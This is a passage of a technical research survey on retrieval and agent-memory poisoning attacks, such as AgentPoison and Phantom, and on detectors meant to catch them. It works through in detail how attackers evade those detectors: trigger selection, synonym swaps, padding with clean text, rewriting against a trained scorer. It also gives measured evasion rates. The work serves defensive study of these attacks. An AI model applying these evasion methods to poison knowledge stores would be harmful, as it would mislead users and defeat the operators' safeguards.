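An attacker can treat the detector as a constraint, which means searching for the most retrievable passage among those that score below τ. Gowda uses the mirror image of this, minimising the anomaly score among passages that stay in the top k. The alternative is a penalty, where the attacker minimises

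L_ret(p*) + λ A(p*)

Here L_ret falls as the passage gets closer to triggered queries, and λ sets how much stealth matters. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo et al., 2026) uses a penalty in its adaptive attack, although its detector examines the language model's internal signals, not embeddings.

A penalty is often easier to optimise, but it can miss solutions. Suppose a passage needs a similarity above 0.65 to be retrieved and a score of at most 0.50 to pass the detector, and the attacker has three candidates:

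| Candidate | Similarity to triggered queries | Anomaly score | Enters the top k | Passes the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| Second | 0.66 | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.20 | No | Yes |

An attacker who maximises similarity minus λ times the score will choose the first candidate when λ is below 0.5 and the third when it is above. No value of λ selects the second, which is the only one that works. The attacker can find it with the constraint version, or with a large enough penalty on only the part of the score above τ, but both require knowing τ. A failed penalty attack is therefore fairly weak evidence that the detector is robust.

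The problem gets easier for an attacker who can also choose the trigger. With an everyday trigger, as in Phantom, the triggered queries and the competing clean passages are fixed, so the attacker can move only the planted passage. An AgentPoison attacker can also move the queries, which changes which clean passages compete with the planted one. This choice can't hurt the attacker, because any given trigger remains available, and it allows a search for a region where competition is weak and the detector's score is low. AgentPoison already imposes two constraints on its trigger, and an adaptive version could add the anomaly score as a third.

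### The gradient-coupling theorem

MemSAD, the storage-time detector that compares new memory entries with recent queries, comes with a theorem about adaptive attackers. In its simplest version, the anomaly score is the similarity to the nearest recent query:

R(x) = maxᵢ cos(x, qᵢ)

Gowda's gradient-coupling theorem covers any score A(x) = g(R(x)) where g is smooth and increasing. By the chain rule, a small change in the embedding x gives

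change in A ≈ g′(R(x)) × change in R

Since g′ is positive, the two changes have the same sign, which completes the proof. An attacker therefore can't reduce the anomaly score without moving the passage away from the nearest recent query. For example, moving a passage from 30 to 31 degrees away from that query lowers its similarity from 0.866 to 0.857, and the anomaly score also falls.

Gowda also proves a converse. If a score isn't an increasing function of R, there is a pair of embeddings in which the one with the higher similarity has the lower anomaly score, and an attacker could move from one to the other. But the operator's threshold may not lie between the two scores, in which case the move doesn't change whether the detector rejects the passage. Other signals can still be useful despite the converse. A detector that rejected entries for either high similarity or a large Mahalanobis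 distance would no longer depend on R alone, but it would let through fewer poisoned passages than the similarity check by itself.

### Queries that the detector has never seen

The theorem is about similarity to recent queries, but the attacker needs similarity to triggered ones. These are the same only if the detector's list includes the triggered queries. Gowda also proves a related guarantee that MemSAD will detect any passage that beats the best clean one by a wide enough margin, but the proof assumes that the list contains the victim's query. The earlier tests showed that the list normally doesn't contain that query when MemSAD runs.

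Suppose all the recent queries lie at 0 degrees and the triggered queries at 80 degrees. A passage at 60 degrees has a similarity of 0.50 to the recent queries and 0.94 to the triggered ones. If the attacker moves it to 80 degrees, its similarity to the recent queries falls to 0.17 and its similarity to the triggered ones rises to 1. This move makes the passage both less suspicious and easier to retrieve, which is the opposite of what the theorem seems to imply.

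Some protection remains if a recent query happens to lie near the triggered ones. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so if a passage is θ degrees from a triggered query, and a recent query is φ degrees from that triggered query, then

R ≥ cos(θ + φ)

as long as the angles add up to no more than 180 degrees. In Gowda's test, AgentPoison's entries were about 39 degrees from triggered queries. A recent query 20 degrees from the triggered ones would guarantee an R of at least 0.52, whereas one 80 degrees away would guarantee nothing useful. Everyday triggers probably leave queries closer to ones in the log, so the bound may have some force against Phantom. An attacker who optimises the trigger can simply make φ large.

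Adding the live query to the list at retrieval time would close this gap.

### The attacker only has to beat the k-th clean passage

Even with the triggered query on the list, the attacker has room to manoeuvre. Call that query q. A passage that passes the simple version of MemSAD can have a similarity of at most τ to q, and the retriever returns it if its similarity exceeds s_k(q). The attacker therefore needs a passage in the window

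s_k(q) < sim(q, p*) ≤ τ

The operator can close the window by lowering τ to s_k(q) or below. But the k clean passages most similar to q all have a similarity of at least s_k(q), so, ignoring ties, the detector would then flag all of them. No threshold on this score can accept the best clean results for a query and also block every passage that would outrank one of them.

An attacker who avoids the detector gives up margin. Without a detector, the planted passage could be almost identical to the triggered query in embedding space. With one, its similarity to the query can't exceed τ. If s_k(q) is 0.60 and τ is 0.70, a passage at 0.65 gets past the detector and into the results. But a rewording of the query that lowered the similarity to 0.58 could push it out, and so could a few new clean passages at 0.66. Gradient coupling is useful because it makes a strong attack fragile, but it doesn't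 rule the attack out.

### Text changes in jumps

Attackers edit words rather than vectors, so the embedding moves in jumps. Gowda presents this as the main loophole in the theorem. If swapping one synonym moves the embedding by at most ε, r swaps change the retrieval similarity and the anomaly score by at most rε each. In Gowda's tests, synonym swaps got most poisoned entries past MemSAD.

I'd put the loophole somewhere else.

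If the anomaly score is an increasing function of R, it can't fall unless R falls, however large the jump. Synonyms help in the same window as before, when a passage starts just above the threshold and the k-th clean passage is some way below it. A small drop in both the score and R is then enough to pass the detector without losing the top-k place.

Jumps can also work against the attacker, since there may be no readable text whose embedding falls inside a narrow window. Gowda argues that finding the smallest edit that moves a passage into the window is NP-hard for one class of encoders, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This is a worst-case result, and simple searches can still succeed on ordinary passages.

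### The score that MemSAD actually uses

MemSAD's deployed score also includes the mean similarity to recent queries, so it isn't a function of R alone. Gowda states that the coupling still holds, meaning that any small change that lowers the combined score also lowers the maximum. The proof shows only that the gradients of the two scores are less than 90 degrees apart, which doesn't imply this. For example, if the gradients are (1, 0) for the maximum and (1, 1) for the combined score, a small step in the direction (1, −2) raises the maximum and lowers the combined score.

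An attacker could exploit this by moving a passage towards the triggered query and away from all the others. The earlier example had 20 recent queries, one of them triggered. An entry with a similarity of 0.78 to the triggered query and 0.45 to the rest scored 0.62. If the attacker raises the first similarity to 0.80 and lowers the others to 0.10, the score falls to 0.47, just under the threshold of about 0.48. Whether real text can produce these similarities depends on the encoder and the queries.

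### Distance from clean passages

A detector that measures distance from clean passages doesn't need access to any queries. It also limits an attacker who tries to avoid it, and the triangle inequality makes this limit precise for a retriever that ranks by cosine similarity.

Let θ be the angle between a triggered query and the planted passage, and θ_k the angle between that query and its k-th nearest clean passage. The retriever returns the planted passage if θ is smaller than θ_k. At most k − 1 clean passages lie closer to the query than θ_k, so the planted passage must be at least

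θ_k − θ

away from every other clean passage. A passage that wins by a wide margin is therefore isolated from nearly all clean ones, while a passage that wins narrowly needn't be.

The medical attack that Xian and colleagues studied had a wide margin of about 33 degrees under MedCPT. An adaptive attacker could move the planted passage straight towards a clean one that lies 48 degrees from the question, and stop 40 degrees from the question. The planted passage would still outrank the clean one but would be only 8 degrees from it.

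Avoiding the detector makes the attack less reliable. If rewording moves the query by φ degrees, the planted passage gets at most φ degrees further away and the clean ones at most φ degrees closer. Retrieval is therefore guaranteed only while φ is less than half the margin, which is 16.5 degrees before the attacker moves the passage to avoid the detector and 4 degrees afterwards. The loss of margin matters especially for trigger attacks, because one passage has to be retrieved for queries on many subjects. The more tightly the trigger clusters those queries, the less margin the attacker needs, so AgentPoison's compactness term could also help an attacker avoid detection.

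An attacker who chooses the trigger can send the queries to an empty region of embedding space without putting the passage there. If the nearest clean passages are 80 degrees from the triggered queries, a planted passage at 75 degrees outranks them and can lie within 5 degrees of a clean one. That 5-degree gap might still stand out under Mahalanobis distance if clean passages barely vary in that direction. AgentPoison doesn't use this approach, because its poisoned keys contain the trigger and so embed in the same region as the queries.

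### Hiding among clean passages

The attacker can instead choose a trigger that moves queries into a region full of clean passages. The planted passage then looks normal, but many clean passages are also close to the query. To be retrieved in the top k, the planted passage must be closer than the k-th closest clean passage for nearly every triggered query. If that clean passage is only 20 degrees from a query, the planted one must be within 20 degrees too.

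A passage in a crowded region may also be retrieved for ordinary queries, where a user or auditor could notice it. In a store of N passages, the average passage appears in the top k for a share k/N of queries. With k = 5, a planted passage that behaves like an average clean one would appear for one query in 200 in an agent's memory of 1,000 entries, but for one in 4.2 million in an index of 21 million. The risk is therefore negligible in a large store, unless the passage's subject is popular. However, a larger store makes it harder for the planted passage to outrank clean ones, because it usually has closer clean passages.

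Research on poisoned classifiers supports the idea that attackers benefit from empty regions. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) analyses triggers that shift every input by the same vector. It proves that, for a shift of a given size, the best direction for the attacker is where the density of clean data falls fastest. If the clean data lie entirely within a subspace, an arbitrarily small shift out of it can be enough for the attack to work. Mahalanobis distance could catch such a shift, though plain distance would miss it.

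*Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) derives a similar result from the density ratio. Poisoning changes a classifier's behaviour on a clean input less when triggered inputs are rare near it compared with clean ones. An attacker who wants to preserve normal behaviour therefore places triggered inputs where clean data are scarce. This also makes them easier to detect with the Neyman–Pearson test, which uses the same ratio. Both results concern models trained on poisoned data, so they apply only by analogy to AgentPoison and Phantom, which don't train anything.

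### What the trade-off proves

If a trigger is selective, triggered and ordinary queries must have different distributions in embedding space. This holds for retrieval without any analogy, because in a fixed store the query's embedding alone determines whether the retriever returns the planted passage. If the two distributions were the same, the retriever could not return the passage for most triggered queries and almost no ordinary ones. With BadRAG under Contriever, checking whether a poisoned passage ranks first would separate the two kinds of query almost perfectly.

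But this difference is between queries, and it doesn't make the planted passage unusual. It also doesn't help an operator who doesn't know which passage to check. When the trigger is a product name, the difference may only be that some queries mention the product.

The geometry proves only that a passage with a large retrieval margin must be isolated from most clean passages. Experiments are needed to determine whether a narrow margin is enough for a useful attack and how many clean passages are just as isolated. The answers may vary between stores, since Thornton reports exploratory evidence that a store's contents affect both how feasible an attack is and how hard it is to detect.

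Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, make the same point about groups of planted passages. These passages must be close to the query and to each other, but honest passages can be too, so a detector may be unable to tell them apart. Their detector, CoordGuard, scores groups at retrieval time. Against a target-question attack with three planted passages, its AUROC ranged from 0.657 to 0.740 across seven encoders. Among queries that retrieved any poisoned passages, removing the highest-scoring group whenever a group formed cut attack success from 57.6% to 16.7%. The same defense cut accuracy without an attack from 32.8% to 19.2%.

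### The distinguishability game

Choudhary and colleagues approach stealth from another direction, with a game like those that cryptographers use to define secure encryption:

1. An arbiter picks a query and retrieves the top k passages from the clean store.
2. The attacker adds a limited number of poisoned passages to the store, and the arbiter retrieves the top k again.
3. The arbiter gives the defender the query and both sets of passages in random order, and the defender guesses which set is poisoned.

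The defender's advantage is the distance between its probability of winning and one half. An attack is perfectly stealthy if no efficient defender has any advantage.

This game gives the defender the clean results for the same query, which no operator has. If the retriever ranks by similarity, a defender who can compute the similarities always wins. A planted passage enters the top k only by displacing a less similar clean one, so the poisoned set always has the higher total similarity. Taken literally, the definition makes stealth impossible against such a retriever, but an operator sees only one set and can't make the comparison.

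Choudhary and colleagues' own defender uses the language model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each word of the response draws on each word of the prompt. It computes each retrieved passage's share of the attention and picks the set where the shares vary more. If ten passages each get 10%, the variance is zero. If one gets 46% and the others 6% each, the variance is 144, far above their filter's threshold of 26.2. In tests with one poisoned passage among ten, counting only attacks that had succeeded, this defender won 78% of games on average. Its win rate ranged from 41% to 99% depending on the model, attack, question set and way of adding up attention. The attacks targeted known questions and used no trigger.

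### Do influential passages have to stand out?

The argument behind this defense is that a few poisoned passages can override many clean ones only if they have an unusually large influence on the response. If nine passages support one answer and the model gives the answer in the tenth, the tenth must have had more influence.

Choudhary and colleagues state the four assumptions that the argument needs. Poisoned passages must be a minority, the clean passages must agree on the correct answer, at least two of them must contain it, and the attacker must be aiming for a particular response. Without the second and third assumptions, a passage's strong influence on the response isn't suspicious, because a good system should rely heavily on a clean passage when no other clean passage contains the answer.

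The link between a passage's influence and the attention it receives is empirical. Choudhary and colleagues don't claim that attention measures a passage's causal effect, and they leave open whether an attacker could make the influence too hard to detect in practice. *When Context Bites* (2026) reports that attention converges on poisoned documents during an attack but is spread across the relevant documents when there is no attack, which gives the link some further support.

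None of this applies to embeddings. The encoder computes a passage's vector before the language model reads anything, so the vector can't reflect how much the passage will influence the response. Two passages that differ only in the year they give for an event can have nearly the same embedding and lead the model to different answers. AgentPoison's malicious content isn't embedded at all. In embedding space, a planted passage only has to outrank the k-th clean passage, and a small margin is enough.

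Attention may not expose every trigger attack either. When AgentPoison fills all k places, the poisoned records are not a minority, and the model could spread its attention evenly across them. Phantom's single document among five results better fits the assumption that poisoned text is a minority, but a detector can measure the attention that document receives only after the model has processed it.

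## Experiments with attackers who know the detector

Few published experiments test these detectors against an adaptive attacker, and the results vary widely. In one, the attacker still got the intended answer on 23% of questions. In another, 97.7% of the attacker's retrieved passages got past a trained scorer. Nobody appears to have tuned a trigger to evade a distance or density-ratio score, so the evidence about trigger attacks is indirect.

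### The rule from image recognition

The rule that researchers must test a detector against attacks built to evade it comes from older research on adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detectors by writing attack objectives that accounted for the detectors. One of the ten estimated the density of clean images' vectors inside the network and flagged images in sparse regions, much as a distance score does with passages.

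Researchers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 defences that had already undergone such tests. Their main advice was to design a new attack for each defence.

An early result on backdoored image classifiers is closer to trigger poisoning. Some defences tried to detect triggered images by looking for a separate cluster in a classifier's internal vectors. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Te Juin Lester Tan and Reza Shokri (2019) trained a backdoored classifier alongside a second network that learned to tell triggered vectors from clean ones. They penalised the classifier when the second network succeeded. The resulting backdoor evaded detectors that relied on this separation.

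That attacker controlled the training. In retrieval, someone who supplies the retriever, as in TrojanRAG, could try the same thing, but an attacker who can only plant text cannot change the encoder.

### Spreading out a group of poisoned passages

GuardRAG removes the most suspicious cluster of similar passages from the results, so an attacker might try to make the poisoned passages less alike. *GuardRAG* describes two tests of this idea. Both use target-question poison and run the detector at retrieval time.

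In one experiment, the attacker splits five poisoned passages into two groups, of three and two, with different meanings. In the other, the attacker generates 15 candidates and uses feedback from the defence to choose five that are spread out but still easy to retrieve.

| | Groups of three and two | Defence-aware choice |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least three poisoned passages in the top ten | 100% | 93% |
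| Attack success without GuardRAG | 76% | 77% |
| Attack success with GuardRAG | 6% | 23% |
| Poisoned passages removed | 99% | 72% |
| Correct answers with GuardRAG | 88% | 64% |

If each test used 100 questions, as the main experiments did, the 95% intervals for attack success with GuardRAG are about 2% to 13% and 15% to 32%. The intervals don't overlap, so the defence-aware choice seems to be the stronger attack.

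The split probably didn't separate the five passages in embedding space, so the 6% result doesn't show how GuardRAG would handle two real clusters. GuardRAG removes at most one cluster per query. If the passages had formed two clusters, it could have removed the group of three and left the pair, for a removal rate of 60%, or 80% if the near-duplicate check also caught one of the pair. A rate of 99% implies that all five passages nearly always landed in one cluster, unless the retriever often returned only the group of three.

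An attacker who knows that GuardRAG ignores clusters of fewer than three could also plant only two passages. In the TrustRAG tests, attacks with two passages succeeded 93% of the time against an undefended system, although that system retrieved five passages rather than ten. *GuardRAG* lists small numbers of poisoned passages as a limitation but doesn't measure attack success with two.

On each question in the defence-aware test, GuardRAG may have either caught the whole group of poisoned passages or missed all of it. If it missed the group on 28% of questions and the attack succeeded at its usual 77% rate on those, overall success would be about 22%, close to the 23% measured. The attack also did damage when it failed, as the model gave neither the attacker's answer nor the correct one on at least 13% of questions, perhaps because GuardRAG had removed useful clean passages.

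This attacker chose five passages from a pool of only 15, which allows 3,003 combinations, and didn't rewrite any of them in response to the feedback. A larger pool, or passages optimised directly against the clustering, could well do better than 23%.

### Synonyms against MemSAD

MemSAD scores a new memory entry by its similarity to recent queries before the agent stores it. Gowda tested it against an attacker who knows the score, the threshold and the statistics behind them. The attacker replaces words in a poisoned entry with synonyms from a list of just over 60 pairs, choosing swaps that lower the anomaly score while keeping the entry in the top k results.

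Gowda reports that 80% to 100% of entries evaded MemSAD after about four or five swaps each, with no loss of retrieval. Other results in the same paper don't support this finding.

There is a limit to how far synonyms can move the score. Let E(c) be an entry's original embedding, E(c′) its embedding after r swaps, and ε the most that one swap can move it. For any query vector q of length one,

|q · E(c′) − q · E(c)| ≤ ‖E(c′) − E(c)‖ ≤ rε

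The swaps can therefore hide only an entry that starts within rε of the threshold.

With Gowda's figures of 0.004 per swap and 5.1 swaps, the score can move by at most about 0.02. When the recent queries contain the trigger, AgentPoison's entries have a similarity of about 0.78 to them, against a threshold of about 0.43. Closing that gap would take nearly 90 swaps, even if every swap had its full effect in the right direction.

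MemSAD missed many of the poisoned entries even without synonym swaps. The table compares the share it missed in the main results, in the synonym test, and in a later table of the paper that gives rates before and after the swaps.

| Attack | Main results, no swaps | Synonym test, after swaps | Later table, no swaps | Later table, after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
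| MINJA | 60% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| InjecMEM | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

In the main results for AgentPoison, which use ordinary queries, MemSAD missed every poisoned entry even before the synonym swaps, so the 100% evasion rate does not show that the swaps had any effect. In the later table, which uses queries that contain the trigger, MemSAD still detected every entry after the swaps.

The MINJA results conflict. MemSAD missed 80% of the altered entries in the synonym test, but according to the later table it caught 80% of them. Gowda also states that after the swaps, MINJA's entries still met the condition for guaranteed detection, with a margin of 0.13 where 0.08 was enough. That fits the later table much better. Someone may have recorded a detection rate of 80% as an evasion rate.

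The unchanged retrieval rate is unsurprising because the search allowed only swaps that kept the entry in the top k. MINJA and InjecMEM also started with low retrieval rates, at 14% and 7% of queries, so their rates could not have fallen much.

The test shows that substituting a few synonyms barely affects retrieval and can push a borderline entry under the threshold. The rates in the later table change in steps of 20 percentage points, which suggests five entries per attack. If so, one MINJA entry and one InjecMEM entry crossed the threshold.

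An operator could respond by lowering the threshold by 0.02, which would offset the swaps' maximum effect but cause more false alarms. In a store of 200 entries, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 standard deviations above the clean mean raised InjecMEM detection from 40% to 60% and false alarms from 0% to 5%.

Gowda instead adds a second check that compares the letter sequences in an entry with those in clean entries. With this check, MemSAD detected 40% of InjecMEM's altered entries, up from none, but the detection rate for MINJA stayed at 80%. The comparison doesn't include false-alarm rates. The attacker also chose the swaps to lower only the embedding score, so an attacker who knew about the letter check might evade detection more often.

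### Rewriting passages to pass a trained scorer

Kumar and Sahaym ran the most successful adaptive attack, against their own retrieval-time scorer. It targets known questions from Natural Questions and uses no trigger.

Unlike a pure distance, the scorer learns from labelled examples of poison as well as clean passages, and it uses more than a passage's position. Besides the embeddings, its inputs include the passage's length, whether the passage repeats the question, other features of the wording, and comparisons with the other retrieved passages. An attacker can change several of these without making the embedding look any more normal.

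The attacker starts from a real passage on the subject, changes only the target fact, avoids repeating the question, and matches the length of clean passages. The attacker then substitutes individual words and checks whether the result gets past the scorer, with at most 500 attempts per passage. The attacker sees only whether the passage got through, not its score. A small separate encoder helps the attacker check that the passage should still be retrieved.

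| | Original poison | Adaptive poison |
|---|---|---|
| Target questions for which the retriever returned the poison | 99% | 87% |
| Retrieved poison that the scorer missed | 3.0% | 97.7% |
| Target questions for which poison reached the prompt | 3% | 85% |
| Clean passages wrongly flagged | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Evading the scorer cost the attacker 12 points of retrieval success, which is small compared with the gain.

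Most of the gain seems to come from the initial rewriting. In a separate run without attempts against the scorer, imitating a real passage and matching its length raised the miss rate to 94.8%, with 86.2% of the poison still retrieved. The 500 attempts may therefore have added only about three points. Rewriting alone also spares the attacker these attempts, each of which in a live system would mean editing a stored passage, waiting for the index to update and finding out whether the passage reached the prompt.

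The effect of the same kind of rewriting varied between document collections. It made the scorer miss every poisoned medical passage, and 95.8% were still retrieved. On legal contracts, the scorer missed 49.7% of the poisoned passages, and 75.7% were still retrieved.

Kumar and Sahaym also ran the adaptive passages through other defences. RAGuard's miss rate rose from 16% to 90%. RAGDefender's rose from zero to 37%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 24%. TrustRAG's first stage missed only 7%, but it discarded 49% of the clean passages, up from 20%. The attacker hadn't tuned the passages to any of these defences, so an attack designed for one of them could weaken it further.

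Attackers can sometimes evade a detector while knowing hardly anything about it. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else, RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages.

### Padding and a distance-based score

DRS, which measures shifts along the directions where clean passages vary least, is the closest thing to a pure distance score in these tests. It had little left to lose against the adaptive passages, since its miss rate only rose from 91% to 94%. (According to the text, that row comes from an early, faulty version of DRS. Its false-alarm rate of about 12% looks more like the corrected version, though, because the faulty one flagged 98.5% of clean passages on the same collection.)

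Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical passages to the length of clean ones. They were studying the effect of length, not trying to defeat DRS, but some kinds of padding hid the poison from DRS almost completely.

| Padding | Missed at DRS's own threshold | Missed at a 5% false-alarm rate | Poison still retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 63.5% | – |
| Sentences from clean passages | 98.8% | 97.7% | 84% |
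| The same sentences with their words shuffled | 99.0% | 98.2% | 96% |
| Made-up words | 60.5% | 49.7% | 97% |

With either kind of clean padding, the AUROC was below 0.54, hardly better than guessing. This is probably because a passage's embedding reflects all of its text, so clean medical vocabulary moves it towards the clean passages, while made-up words don't. The passages likely remained easy to retrieve because they still repeated the target question.

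The padding makes the planted passages harder to distinguish from clean ones, with a modest drop in retrieval. This doesn't show that the same padding would defeat the Mahalanobis detector of Xian and colleagues, which already did far better than DRS. But if that detector was detecting the switch from a medical question to an unrelated subject, medical padding could make the planted passages look less unusual.

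### Triggers tuned against a distance score

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to optimise the trigger itself to evade detection by a distance or density-ratio score. AgentPoison, MemPoison and MemVenom optimise in the opposite direction, moving triggered text away from clean text in embedding space. In Gowda's synonym test, which includes AgentPoison, the attacker changes words in the stored entry but doesn't search for a less conspicuous trigger.

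The AgentPoison and MemPoison ablations give a rough idea of how much retrieval success an attacker who knows the detector might lose. Without the term that pushes triggered text away from clean text, retrieval success was well below that of the full attacks but still at least 26%, which is high enough to be dangerous.

Evading a detector could weaken the attack more or less than dropping the term did in the ablations. Dropping the term doesn't guarantee that the poison will pass a detector, because the trigger may still lead to an unusual region. But an attacker who searched specifically for triggers with both a low anomaly score and little competition might find better ones than those in the ablations.

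The closest test of density ratios is the attack on Kumar and Sahaym's scorer, whose estimated probability amounts to a density ratio over its inputs. That attack used no trigger and worked largely by changing the text features, so it can't show how a ratio based only on embeddings would perform under attack.

Choudhary and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on a filter that uses the language model's attention weights. Their attacker knows the whole system, including the document store, and adapts methods for jailbreaking language models to make the model's attention to the poisoned passage less unusual. These attacks succeeded at most 35% of the time. The result doesn't apply to detectors that use embeddings, but it shows that an attacker who fully knows a defence can still fail against it.

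### Knowledge, attempts and recalibration

The three attacks on detectors that use embeddings gave the attacker very different resources:

| Target of the attack | What the attacker knows | Attempts against the detector | Can the detector adjust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardRAG, defence-aware choice | The retriever, the questions and feedback from the defence | Number not reported | It sets a new clustering threshold for each query, up to a fixed cap |
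| MemSAD, synonyms | The score, the threshold and the statistics behind it | No limit reported | No |
| Trained scorer, rewriting | Whether each passage gets through | Up to 500 per passage | No |

An attacker's freedom to change the text seems to matter more than knowledge of the detector. The attacker facing the trained scorer saw only its decisions but got nearly everything past it, while the MemSAD attacker knew the exact threshold and may have hidden only a few borderline entries. The MemSAD attacker could only swap synonyms, and the GuardRAG attacker could only choose among finished passages, whereas the attacker facing the trained scorer could start again from a different passage.

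Kumar and Sahaym note that even with 500 attempts, their attack used far fewer resources than the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2026), which got past 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They also didn't use a language model or human experts to guide the search, so they treat their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

GuardRAG adjusts its clustering threshold to the distances between the retrieved passages, which include the attacker's own. The attacker therefore partly controls the threshold, so the adjustment doesn't only help the defender.

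Resetting a threshold by hand helps only while the detector still ranks most poison above clean passages. After padding the medical poison, Kumar and Sahaym reset their scorer's threshold based on clean passages' scores. The miss rate fell from 98.3% to 75.0%, while the false alarm rate rose by 1.5 percentage points. When they also removed the copied question, the new threshold reduced the miss rate by only about three points.

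The scorer's AUROC against the rewritten passages on Natural Questions was 0.518, which is close to chance, so changing the threshold would not have made it effective. The operator would have to retrain the scorer on examples of the new attack. None of these experiments tests whether retraining works, or how quickly an attacker could evade the retrained scorer.
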